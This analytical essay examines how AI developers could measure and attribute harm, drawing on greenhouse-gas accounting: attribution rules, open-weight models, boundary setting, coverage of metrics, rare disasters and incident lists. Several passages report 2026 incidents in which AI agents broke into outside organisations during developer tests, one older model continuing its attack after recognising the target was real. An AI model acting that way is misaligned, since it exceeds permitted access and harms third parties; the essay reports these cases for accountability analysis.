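Each rule accounts for the whole loss if all three firms use it. If each firm chose the rule that made it look best, they would report $0, $36,000 and $0, leaving $84,000 of the workers' losses unreported. If each chose the rule that gave it the largest share, they would report $242,000 in total.

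The firms could also count the same harm more than once or not at all. If each firm reported every loss it had contributed to, all three would report the second month's $60,000, and the developer and the software company would also report the first month's $60,000. The three reports would then add up to $300,000. If the developer counted only losses from its own products, the software company blamed the model and the chain blamed the software company, the reports would add up to zero.

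The control rule is simple, and it assigns the harm to a firm that can act on it quickly. But a developer could reduce its reported harm by selling its model through other firms, even if the workers lost just as much. Under the benefit rule, the developer could reduce its reported harm by cutting its price, which would lower its share of the gains and therefore of the harm without making the model safer. The causal rule is the most useful for prevention because it identifies the failures that mattered, but it is also the hardest to apply because it requires establishing what would have happened without each failure.

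SB 53 uses a causal test but doesn't divide the harm among the developers who contributed to it. Under its definition of catastrophic risk, a developer's activities must "materially contribute" to the harm. If two developers' models contributed to the same catastrophe, both would have to report it. The state could remove the duplicate before publishing its annual summary, but someone adding up the companies' own figures might unknowingly count the catastrophe twice.

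Emissions accounting accepts some double counting. For example, a power station's direct emissions also count towards its customers' scope 2 emissions. An AI developer could publish both the full harm it contributed to and its own share of that harm. The full figure shows how much harm the developer might help prevent, and the shares can be added across firms that use the same rule to assign them.

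Anthropic's tests show how hard it can be to divide responsibility. Its evaluation partner, Irregular, provided the test environments. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the companies had left access open. Either company could have checked the connection or monitored the tests more closely, so under a control rule each could argue that the other was responsible. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if the responsibility were its alone, which is a sensible way to get problems fixed. Using this approach as an accounting rule would need care, because if Irregular did the same and a regulator added their reports, the three breached organisations would be counted as six.

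### Open-weight and stolen models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Suppose a fraudster downloads one, trains it to imitate bank staff and uses it to steal $1 million. At the time of the fraud, the developer cannot switch off the copy and earns nothing from it, so the control and benefit rules may assign all the harm to the fraudster and none to the developer. Because fraudsters don't publish safety reports, the 15 units from copied, modified or stolen models in the running example could be missing from every company's figures.

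The control rule works better if it covers earlier decisions. The developer controlled whether to publish the weights and, if the model was stolen, at least some of the security. Developers already accept some of this responsibility when they commit to protecting the weights.

A causal rule can also give the developer a share, though the developer may argue that the fraudster could have used another open-weight model just as well. SB 53 limits a similar argument. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model, the kind of broadly trained model that chatbots use. A developer therefore cannot exclude a risk on the grounds that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

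The fraud victims' losses belong in the total even if the developer is responsible for only some of them. People who favour open release can fairly object that a developer should not answer forever for everything strangers do with its model. That justifies limiting the developer's share. Open weights also let outside researchers find and repair faults, which is a reason to report the benefits separately.

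Under SB 53, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment. The developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its models, which could include incidents involving modified copies if it learns of them. Someone who adapts a copy using little computing power would not normally count as a frontier developer, so they would not have to report these incidents. Theft of the weights is reportable if it results in death or injury, or if the harm reaches the catastrophic threshold. The theft of a model that is then used for $10 million of fraud would normally meet neither condition.

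### The model, the system or the company

Lawmakers also disagree about what to regulate, and their choice affects which records are available for measuring harm. One option is to regulate models, because a flaw in one model can spread to every product built on it, and a regulator can examine a few powerful models more easily than thousands of products. SB 53 takes this approach, using the computing power used to train a model to determine whether the law covers it.

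The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of a model. A request for a persuasive email may come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model often has no information that distinguishes them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse should be mainly outside the model, for example in the email systems that catch fraudulent messages. On this view, the system in use is a better unit to measure than the model alone, because it includes the people, permissions and safeguards around the model.

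The 2026 incidents give this view some support. OpenAI says the safeguards on its released products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe, and Anthropic says its own would have blocked the behaviour in its tests. But the models also mattered, since one of Anthropic's older models continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while its newest model stopped. Anthropic cautions that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but they are a reason to keep records on models as well as systems.

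A 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that develop the most advanced AI. A company might qualify, for example, by how much it spends on AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought that thresholds based on training compute would become outdated as developers found other ways to improve their models. They also argued that some dangers come from a company's wider activities, including its security and internal use of AI. The Hugging Face breach fits that argument. It involved more than one model, and nobody connected the warning signs from different parts of the company in time, so an inspector who looked only at GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed much of the cause.

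Company-based rules have gaps too. A small firm can modify a powerful open-weight model, and a criminal group can steal one. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future. The law uses computing power to determine which models it covers, and it places heavier duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train an equally powerful model and avoid some of those duties.

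The overall report for a harm metric is most practical at the company level, because only the developer can combine its records of training, testing and internal use. The developer still needs separate records for models and systems to find out what to fix. In the payroll example, the developer's report would include its $50,000 share of the loss, and its record for the model would show the error in the overtime rules. The missing check would appear in the software company's records, so the developer would need access to them to understand the whole loss.

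## Why a full-lifecycle boundary is hard to set

A full harm boundary is easy to justify in principle, but even with every record from the payroll example, the developer would have to decide how far to follow the harm. If an underpaid worker missed her rent and lost her flat, the developer would need a rule for whether the eviction counts.

### The case for a full boundary

The case for a full-lifecycle boundary assumes that harm outside a metric's boundary is as real as harm inside it. A pensioner who loses $1,000 to a fraudster using a stolen copy of a model is as badly off as one who loses it through the developer's own chat product. An attribution rule may reduce the developer's share of that loss, but the pensioner has still lost $1,000.

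The case also assumes that a developer can influence many of the harms a narrow metric omits. In the running example, metric A omits 70 units of harm, 16 of which come from training, testing and internal use, which the developer controls directly. The developer can affect the 20 units from other firms' products through the filters it supplies and the terms on which it sells access. It loses most of its influence over harm from copied models once the weights are published or stolen, but that harm is still relevant to deciding whether to publish the weights and how well to guard them.

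The last premise is that a developer can improve its score on a narrow metric by moving harm outside the metric's boundary. Suppose a companion chatbot causes 10 of the 30 units of harm in the developer's chat product. If the developer sells the chatbot to another firm, which runs it on the same model for the same users, Metric A falls by a third, from 30 to 20, while total harm stays at 100. This is leakage, the part of a measured reduction that reappears as harm outside the metric.

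Narrow accounting boundaries have already made AI development look less expensive than it was. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported a direct cost of under $6 million for developing its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues warn that if laws relied on such counts, developers would shift work into activities the counts exempted. The DeepSeek case shows how much a count can leave out, but it doesn't show that any developer has shifted work in this way.

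Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on a model, with a few exceptions. One exception is work done only to reduce risks to society, because counting that spending might discourage the work. A harm metric can't safely copy this exception. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and exempting safety tests could remove the whole breach from the total. Counting harm from safety tests does give developers a small reason to test less, which is a drawback of a full-lifecycle boundary.

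These premises support estimating the total harm inside a full boundary, but they don't require every metric to cover all of it. The team that maintains the chat filter may be better off with metric A, as long as someone else tracks the other 70 units of harm.

### What makes the boundary hard to draw

**Causal chains have no natural end.** If an AI payroll agent underpays a worker, her landlord may evict her, and her son may have to change schools and fall behind. Each event depends on the one before, but the landlord and the school also make choices, so the agent's contribution becomes harder to separate from other causes.

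Emissions accountants have the same problem. Gillenwater (2025), in *What is GHG Accounting?*, gives the example of a cotton grower whose cotton ends up in socks. People wash the socks in hot water, and the gas that heats the water falls within the grower's value chain. He points out that a complete value chain has no objective definition, so a company cannot know when it has finished counting its emissions.

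Gillenwater would consider drawing the boundary to exclude work that no company in the industry would sensibly do itself. For example, a cotton grower would not run water heaters. An AI developer might run a payroll service but would be unlikely to become a landlord, so this test would count the underpayment and probably leave out the eviction. The test is less helpful in other cases because a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a single industry, and its developer could plausibly run a clinic's booking system, a legal advice line or an investment service.

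A supply chain can also loop when a supplier is also a customer. For example, a firm that labels a developer's training data may use the developer's chatbot to write instructions for its staff. If the instructions expose staff to disturbing images without warning, the harm comes from the firm in both roles.

**Other parties hold the data.** Outsiders struggle to find out even electricity use, which is simple to meter. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, reports that no major provider publishes its energy use per token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The EU's AI Act requires developers to document energy consumption for regulators but not for customers. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) leaves training, development and hardware manufacture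 out of its estimates, partly because information about commercial services is missing. It acknowledges that the impact of these omitted stages can be substantial.

The provider at least has the figures for electricity use, but there may be nobody who has them for harm. After a fraud, the bank knows how much its customer lost but not which model wrote the message. The developer may have the conversation but not know whether anyone paid. Privacy rules may prevent the two from combining their records.

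**Some harms appear years later.** Suppose that each year a coding model is in use, it introduces security flaws that cause 10 units of harm, spread evenly over five years starting that year. The developer would record only 2 units in the first year and 10 in the fifth, although the model was equally unsafe throughout. If the developer fixed the model at the end of the fifth year, it would still record 8 units in the sixth from the earlier flaws.

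The alternative is to forecast the later harm and count all 10 units in the year the model writes the code. The developer then gets immediate credit for an improvement, but that credit depends on the forecast. Corporate emissions reports mix the two approaches, often counting a product's lifetime emissions in a single year alongside that year's emissions from employees' commuting. In a later essay in his series for the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, Gillenwater complains that this makes trends hard to interpret. Reporting recorded and forecast harm separately could avoid this problem in a harm total.

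**Nobody has identified every type of harm.** A boundary can include only the types of harm that someone has thought of, so metric B covers 65% of the known total. If researchers discovered another 30 units of harm that metric B did not capture, its coverage would drop to 50% without any change in the AI systems.

Emissions accounting has had to revise its lists too. In 2013, the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol updated the list of gases that companies must report, and it is now considering a sixteenth category of value-chain emissions for activities outside the existing fifteen. An "other" category lets developers count harms that nobody has classified, but only once someone has noticed them. When a developer adds a new type of harm to its list, it also has to recalculate earlier years, or the total will appear to jump.

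**Uncertainty grows with distance from the developer.** In the running example, the developer might estimate harm from its chat product at 27 to 33 units. It has fewer records from other firms, so its estimate for their products might be 10 to 30 units. For copied models, the range might be 5 to 45. Halving the harm from the chat product would save about 15 units, but that could easily be hard to detect in a total that includes the 40-unit range for copied models. The developer needs to keep the rows separate so that a poor estimate of one doesn't hide progress in another.

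### Truncation error and cut-off rules

A life cycle analyst often starts at a factory, traces the processes of its suppliers and then their suppliers, and stops when the data or the budget runs out. The total omits everything further back, and this shortfall is called truncation error. In a 2000 paper, Manfred Lenzen estimated that this error could be on the order of 50%, depending on the product.

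The missing part can be large even if every missing process is small. In this invented supply chain, each firm has ten suppliers, and each supplier emits 6% as much as its customer:

| | Number of firms | Emissions per firm | Combined emissions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factory | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Its direct suppliers | 10 | 2.4 | 24 |
| Their suppliers | 100 | 0.144 | 14.4 |
| All firms further back | Thousands | Less than 0.01 | 21.6 |
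| **Total** | | | **100** |

If a cut-off rule lets an analyst omit any firm that contributes less than 1% of the total, it excludes every firm further up the supply chain than the direct suppliers. Each of these firms emits at most 0.144 units, but together they emit 36. A harm boundary that ignored every small deployer could fail in the same way.

A better rule limits the combined omissions. The GHG Protocol's 2011 standard for scope 3, a company's indirect value-chain emissions, requires companies to account for all of these emissions and to "disclose and justify any exclusions" (quoted in a 2025 GHG Protocol presentation). The GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Standard Revisions* (2026) proposes that companies include at least 95% of required scope 3 emissions. But a company can't know that it has included 95% of the total without estimating the total. Gillenwater objects that companies can easily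 manipulate that estimate, so a 5% allowance means little.

Analysts can estimate total emissions by combining tables of what each industry buys from every other with each industry's emissions. These tables cover the whole economy, so they include distant suppliers, but they replace a company's actual suppliers with industry averages, which can cause large errors. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on an advanced model. A method based on spending gives 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), while one based on the amount of text processed gives 3.7 to 5.4 tonnes. Llopis-Garcia, who works for a company in this field, finds that spending-based figures are 1.7 to 12.3 times his physical estimates, though he has not tested his own method against metered energy.

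Tracing individual processes can miss distant emissions, while industry averages include them but may get the amount badly wrong. An analyst can use detailed data for the nearest processes and averages for the rest, which gives at least a rough estimate of the emissions the detailed data leaves out.

Casper and colleagues propose a cut-off rule under which an AI developer would not have to count the cost of open models and datasets that it obtained free from others, partly because their origins are often impossible to trace. They suggest an exception for material that the same developer released recently, for example within six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and then exclude its cost from the total for the finished one. The rule is practical for measuring costs, but if it were applied to harm, it could leave real harm out of the total. If a public dataset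 contained stolen medical records and every developer that used it relied on the rule, none of them would report the breach of privacy.

### What boundaries do to AI's measured footprint

The environmental footprint of AI is a rare case in which researchers have measured the effect of widening a boundary. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, used data from Google's own servers to estimate the energy behind the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025:

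| Part of the system | Energy per prompt (watt-hours) |
|---|---:|
| AI chips while active | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for use | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data-centre overhead | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.24** |

The active chips use 58% of the energy, so the wider boundary gives a figure about 1.7 times what counting them alone would give. Elsworth and colleagues also report that their figure is 2.4 times the 0.10 watt-hours produced by a method closer to earlier studies. That comparison overstates the effect of the boundary, because the narrower method also uses data from only the most efficient tenth of data centres.

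Both figures omit training, data storage, users' devices and networks outside Google's data centres, so even the wider boundary covers only serving the model. Elsworth and colleagues exclude the devices and outside networks because Google does not control them, and they leave training to future work.

A study with a wider boundary doesn't always report a higher number. Google's total is well below an earlier estimate of about 3 watt-hours for a ChatGPT prompt, which relied on assumptions about the hardware and the length of the conversation. Elsworth and colleagues also note that two benchmarks of the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1, differed by a factor of six. Poor measurement can therefore affect an estimate more than leaving out parts of the system.

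A small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, so Elsworth and colleagues chose the median to keep these prompts from skewing their estimate of typical use. But multiplying a median by the number of prompts doesn't give the total. If 99 prompts use 0.2 watt-hours each and one uses 50, the total is 69.8 watt-hours, more than three times the 20 you get by multiplying the median of 0.2 by 100. A safety metric based on the typical conversation would miss rare, severe harm for the same reason.

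Google also reports that the median prompt's energy use fell by a factor of 33 in a year. The study does not give the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether total energy use rose or fell. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a research review, warns that lowering emissions per request does not necessarily reduce overall energy demand.

Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) uses a wider boundary that includes the manufacture of servers. It reports a life cycle assessment, commissioned by the company, of its Mistral Large 2 model. Up to January 2025, the model's impact was 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e, 281,000 cubic metres of water and resource depletion equivalent to 660 kilograms of antimony, a scarce metal. A 400-token response from Mistral's assistant adds 1.14 grams of CO₂e and 45 millilitres of water, excluding users' devices. Mistral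 calls the study a first approximation. Making AI chips accounts for a significant part of the total, but the assessment had to approximate its impacts because no reliable inventory of them exists.

It is also unclear what the 20,400 tonnes cover. Mistral labels them the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage", and The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* interprets the figure as training plus 18 months of operation. If it all came from training, it would add about 20 grams to each response when spread over 1 billion responses, far more than the 1.14 grams from producing the response, but only 0.2 grams when spread over 100 billion. Similarly, in an example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up between 32% and 56% of the footprint, depending on how much text the model processes over its lifetime. Developers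 of the most advanced models do not disclose the amount of text their models process.

Mistral's response appears to emit more than 30 times as much CO₂e as Google's prompt and to use about 170 times as much water. These gaps don't establish that Google's system is that much cleaner, because the studies cover different models and requests, and Google's water figure covers only cooling at its data centres. Google also subtracts its purchases of clean energy, while Mistral uses the average emissions of the local grid. Using local averages would raise Google's figure from 0.03 grams of CO₂e to about 0.09.

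Even Mistral's boundary leaves out what people do with the answers. Carbone 4, the consultancy that worked on the assessment, wants future accounts to include the activities that AI encourages, some of which can produce high emissions. For example, an oil company might use a model to find a new field. Burning that oil could produce much higher emissions than running the model, but the analyst would have to estimate how much of the oil the company would have found anyway.

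### The dispute over scope 3

Gillenwater thinks scope 3 has made corporate reporting unworkable. Several companies can be responsible for the same tonne of emissions, and he knows of no company that has mapped all the physical sources in its value chain. Most companies instead estimate scope 3 from their spending or purchases. If a car maker helps its steel supplier cut emissions, an estimate based on spending doesn't change. The car maker can lower that estimate only by buying less steel.

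He also argues that no single metric can hold a company accountable, track its progress, reveal its risks and reward it for helping others. He would replace it with four statements:

- A physical inventory of emissions from identified sources, with a narrower boundary set for each industry.
- An account of the emissions that the company's actions have avoided elsewhere.
- Indicators of technological change, such as the share of electric cars that a manufacturer sells.
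- A rough analysis of the whole value chain to find the largest sources, updated only after major changes.

NewClimate Institute, a climate research organisation, defends counting value-chain emissions. These emissions are the largest part of most companies' footprints, and the word "indirect" makes them sound harder to control than they are. A car maker, for example, largely determines the emissions from driving its cars by choosing whether to build petrol or electric ones. NewClimate adds that companies changed suppliers quickly during the pandemic, so they could also switch to cleaner ones.

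NewClimate is right that companies have more influence than "indirect" suggests. But the pandemic example doesn't resolve Gillenwater's complaint about measurement, since an estimate based on spending might not change if a company switched to cleaner steel at the same price. NewClimate is more concerned that companies will use accounting debates to avoid responsibility. It criticises Carbon Measures, an initiative whose backers include ExxonMobil, because passing emissions along the value chain could remove them from the producer's accounts. Carbon Measures says it wants to complement the existing system.

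Gillenwater and NewClimate disagree mainly on whether the value-chain total should remain central to how companies report their emissions. Gillenwater would still make oil companies count the emissions from burning their fuel, which is NewClimate's clearest case. NewClimate accepts that emissions inventories have loopholes and may not be the best basis for targets. Both would use the full value chain to find the largest sources, and both favour indicators of technological change.

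An AI developer could face both problems. If it left out other firms' products, it could improve its figures by selling the companion chatbot to another firm. If it included them by multiplying sales by an industry-average rate of harm, it could lower the result only by selling less, not by adding a safeguard. Including those products and collecting evidence about each important one would solve both problems, but it is expensive.

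The GHG Protocol has not settled the dispute, and its standards board has not approved the 95% rule, which is still a working draft. In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) merged the revision of scope 3 into a single corporate standard, which the organization expects to publish with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to Mondaq's *GHG Protocol Announces ISO Partnership To Develop Unified Carbon Accounting Standards*, public consultation should begin in the second quarter of 2027, with publication in the fourth quarter of 2028. Under one model being considered, companies would report physical emissions, market instruments such as clean-energy certificates, and the effects of their actions in separate statements. This is consistent with part of Gillenwater's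 argument, but the physical statement would still include value chains.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Analysts can add a data centre's emissions to those of a chip factory because they convert methane and other gases into a common unit, CO₂e, based on how much each gas warms the climate over a set period, usually 100 years. No physical conversion exists between a leaked medical record and a death. Mistral's assessment reported carbon, water and resource depletion separately, even though all three are environmental.

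Emissions accountants can also check their work against an outside total. National statistics and economic tables cover whole economies, so researchers can use them to tell when tracing individual processes has missed something. No equivalent total exists for harm from AI. A developer could adopt a 95% rule, but nobody would have an independent figure to test it against.

Averages are less reliable for estimating harm from AI than for estimating emissions. Multiplying the electricity a server uses by the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour gives a reasonable estimate of the emissions from running it. Multiplying the number of conversations by an average harm could be badly wrong, because a single conversation that helps someone carry out a major cyberattack might do more damage than all the others combined. Averages can also go out of date as people respond to safeguards. If one developer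 blocks fraudsters, they may move to another model, which would make last year's average a poor guide to this year's harm.

The advice to state exclusions and keep the boundary consistent still applies to AI, and so does using rough estimates to look for large omissions. Gillenwater's objection to relying on one number applies more strongly to AI, because a developer's separate statements would not even share a unit.

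## The share of total harm that a metric captures

A developer that has drawn even a rough harm boundary can estimate each metric's coverage, which is the share of the harm inside the boundary that the metric captures. In the running example, coverage is 30% for metric A and 65% for metric B. The developer has to measure the captured harm and the total harm over the same period, against the same baseline and in the same unit.

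A developer can often use its own records to estimate how much harm a metric captures, but it rarely has good evidence for the total. Other percentages are easier to calculate, and a reader could easily mistake them for the share of total harm that the metric captures.

### Percentages that resemble coverage

A developer can test for most categories of risk and still miss most of the harm. In the running example, Metric B counts three of the seven sources of harm and captures 65 units. A metric that counted data collection, training and testing, and internal use would also count three sources but capture only 20 units.

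The same thing can happen with real test results. Yu and colleagues' formula for exposure, the failure rate multiplied by how common the requests are, gives these results for Claude 3 Haiku:

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful responses per million queries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
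| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last two results differ from those Yu and colleagues report, which don't follow from their formula. A set of tests that left out sexual content would cover three of the four categories but only about 15% of the estimated exposure. The share of harm it covers could differ from both figures, because one bad answer about self-harm may do more damage than many bad answers with sexual content.

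The share of usage that a developer monitors can be just as misleading. Suppose a developer scans 90% of the conversations in its chat product, and the other 10% belong to business customers whose contracts forbid scanning. If fraudsters open business accounts to avoid scanning and cause half of the product's harm, the developer monitors 90% of conversations but only 50% of the harm.

Published figures on monitoring are even further from measuring coverage, because they usually count organisations or products. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites figures showing that fewer than half of organisations actively monitor the AI systems they run, and only 9% of small firms do. It also reports that 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a plan for surveillance after deployment. The FDA figure gives a tool used in thousands of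 hospitals the same weight as a tool used in one clinic.

Accurate measurement doesn't guarantee high coverage either. Metric A could measure harm in the chat product perfectly and still miss the other 70 units. Even if Metric B were off by 20% in either direction, giving a reading between 52 and 78, it would still cover far more of the harm.

Errors inside a metric's own scope affect its coverage, though, and they can be hard to see. Suppose the filter behind metric A misses 10 of the 30 units of harm and wrongly counts harmless answers as another 10. The metric still reads 30, the correct total, but it captures only 20 units of real harm.

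### What rare events do to coverage

Suppose the developer's models could also cause a disaster that the table of 100 units left out. It has a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year and would do 10,000 units of harm, so it adds 100 units to the expected annual total. Neither metric counts it. If the original 100 units arrive evenly from year to year, the figures look like this:

| | A year without the disaster | A year with the disaster | Expected annual value |
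|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total harm | 100 | 10,100 | 200 |
| Share captured by metric A | 30% | 0.3% | 15% |
| Share captured by metric B | 65% | 0.6% | 32.5% |

Metric A's coverage is 15%, but no single year's records will show that figure. In 99 years out of 100, they will show 30%. A developer that kept perfect records for a decade would have about a 90% chance of seeing 30% every year.

Coverage also depends heavily on the yearly probability of the disaster, which can't be determined precisely from records. If that probability were 1 in 1,000, metric A's coverage would be 27%. At 1 in 10, it would be under 3%. Ten years without a disaster would not be enough to determine the probability, because even a disaster with a 26% chance each year has about a 1 in 20 chance of not happening in ten years. At that rate, the expected total harm would be about 2,700 units, and metric A would capture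 1% of it.

The developer therefore needs other evidence about the probability, such as near misses, expert judgement or a model of the steps that lead to the disaster. It can also publish the metric's coverage with and without rare events, for example "30% of routine harm, and perhaps 15% of all expected harm". Two figures are clumsier than one, but they show readers how much the estimate depends on a guess about disasters.

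A metric that tracked only the disaster would cover half of all expected harm, but if it counted only losses that had already happened, it would read zero in 99 years out of 100.

### Estimating a total that nobody has recorded

Overlapping lists of harm that has already happened can help estimate how much is missing from them. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch and checks how many are marked. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

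Two lists of AI incidents can take the place of the two catches. Suppose one list has 200 entries, another has 150, and 60 incidents appear on both. The second list caught 60 of the 200 incidents on the first, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all incidents, its 150 entries imply a total of 500:

*estimated total = (entries on list 1 × entries on list 2) ÷ entries on both = (200 × 150) ÷ 60 = 500*

Together the lists contain 290 different incidents (200 plus 150, minus the 60 on both). That leaves an estimated 210 incidents on neither list. The overlap could have been a little larger or smaller by chance, so a standard calculation puts the total between roughly 420 and 580.

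The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both lists draw on the same set of incidents, with the same definition, places and period.
- Researchers can tell when two entries describe the same incident. If they recognised only 40 of the 60 matches, the estimate would rise to 750.
- Every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list.
- An incident's presence on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to appear on the other.

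AI incident lists make all of these harder to satisfy. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, draws on three public repositories and warns that they may record related events separately, which makes matching harder.

News coverage is the bigger problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both take incidents from news articles. Suppose AI systems caused 1,000 incidents and only 500 reached the press. Two teams that read the news separately could compile lists of 200 and 150 incidents, with 60 in common. The formula would again give 500, but this would estimate only the incidents that reached the press, because the other 500 could not appear on either list. If both teams were also more likely to notice the most famous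 cases, the lists would overlap more and the estimate would fall below 500.

Copying between lists makes the underestimate worse. The MIT tracker relabels records from the AIID, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), so comparing the two would show almost complete overlap and imply that hardly any incidents were missing. Similarly, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which merges aviation accident records from several countries, does not estimate the number of missing accidents because it already includes the compilations that would have served as a second list.

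A better second list for AI would come from a source that doesn't depend on journalists, such as a survey of fraud victims or a sample of insurance claims. With three or more lists, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between them. But the method still misses incidents that could never appear on any list, and it can't estimate disasters that haven't happened yet.

Estimating the missing harm requires knowing how severe the missing incidents are, as well as how many there are. In the example, the two lists hold 290 of about 500 incidents, or 58%. If each recorded incident did 1 unit of harm and each missing one did 0.2, the lists would contain 87% of the harm. If each missing incident did 5 units, the lists would contain only 22%. Journalists tend to report dramatic cases, which makes the higher figure more likely, but they also overlook slow harms that may be large in total.

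### What AI safety tests measure

Researchers have counted what AI safety tests look for, which is a useful guide to what they might be missing. Yu and colleagues coded each of the 210 benchmarks in their review by the kind of risk it tests, how it treats probability and severity, and how its scores relate to the world. They sorted the risks using the Rumsfeld matrix, a tool from risk management that separates what people are aware of from what they understand:

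| Kind of risk | What the benchmark looks for | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|---:|
| Known knowns | Established problems, usually with fixed prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | New forms of problems that researchers expect, such as new ways around a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented in other research but seldom tested as safety issues, such as errors on unfamiliar data | 5 |
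| Unknown unknowns | Failures that nobody anticipated | 2 |

The first row accounts for 81% of the benchmarks, but the share of harm they cover could be higher or lower. Established problems might cause nearly all of today's harm, in which case the concentration would be sensible. They might also cause very little of the total expected harm if an unforeseen failure could be disastrous. Yu and colleagues treat their counts as indicating trends, not as precise measurements.

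Few benchmarks measure the likelihood or severity of harm, both of which are needed to estimate expected harm. Yu and colleagues object that some present a failure rate as a probability, although it describes only a model's responses to a particular set of prompts. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Of all the benchmarks, 68% test a single exchange, so they can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation.

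Yu and colleagues show how an analyst might estimate a loss from a failure rate. They take a 0.6% failure rate on copyright tests for GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and imagine a platform with 3.6 million queries a year, of which 1% are attempts to get around the safeguards. The platform would have about 216 failures a year. If 0.2% of them lead to a legal claim, and a typical award is about $32,000, its expected liability is on the order of $10,000 a year.

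The calculation is rough, as they acknowledge, but it illustrates how a metric can miss most of what it is meant to measure. With those inputs, about 499 of every 500 infringements never lead to a claim. A company that measured copyright harm by its legal costs would leave out all the copyright holders who didn't sue.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of AI ethics research, found a similar concentration. It collected 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them by ethical principle, part of the system assessed and type of harm. Fairness, transparency, privacy and trust account for about 90% of the measures, and fairness alone for 46%. About 57% of the measures assess the model, 43% its output, 25% how users interact with the output and 16% the data. A measure can fall into more than one group.

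Rismani and colleagues conclude that many measures are far removed from where people experience harm, and that few come with guidance on what score should prompt a change. Most of their search covered papers published between 2017 and August 2023, before AI agents were in wide use, so the balance may have shifted. In any case, the number of measures is a poor guide to how much harm they cover. A hundred ways to compare error rates between men and women may capture little more harm than one good comparison, but a single measure of deaths could capture a great deal.

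### Catalogued risks and recorded incidents

Lists of possible risks show which stages of an AI system's life researchers think about. The latest version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. Among the risks with enough detail to classify, 62% arise after deployment and 13% before it. The other 25% span both periods or have no clear timing.

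The 13% is a share of entries on a list, and each entry counts equally, whether it describes plagiarism or a pandemic. The repository doesn't record likelihood or severity. Its size also depends on how many frameworks it includes. It started with about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). Many frameworks discuss the same subjects, so commonly discussed risks appear repeatedly.

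The repository is more useful for finding gaps. Slattery and colleagues divide AI risks into 24 subdomains, and the average framework addresses eight of them. 7% of frameworks include risks from interactions between AI agents, as in the cold store example. A developer that built its metrics from one typical framework would probably never look for such harm.

Recorded incidents are even more concentrated in the period after release. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, an undated summary classes only 2% of reported incidents as happening before deployment. Harm before deployment may be rare, but the break-ins during developers' tests in 2026 suggest that it may instead be underreported. Outsiders often have no way to report an agent's misbehaviour inside a company, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that they can't analyse incident reports that developers don't share.

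The number of recorded incidents is rising quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports 362 incidents in the AIID for 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year before 2022. The OECD monitor, which automatically gathers news in several languages, peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average reached 326 a month. At that pace it would record about 3,900 a year, nearly eleven times the AIID's figure for 2025. Most of that gap presumably comes from differences in how the two sources collect and define incidents.

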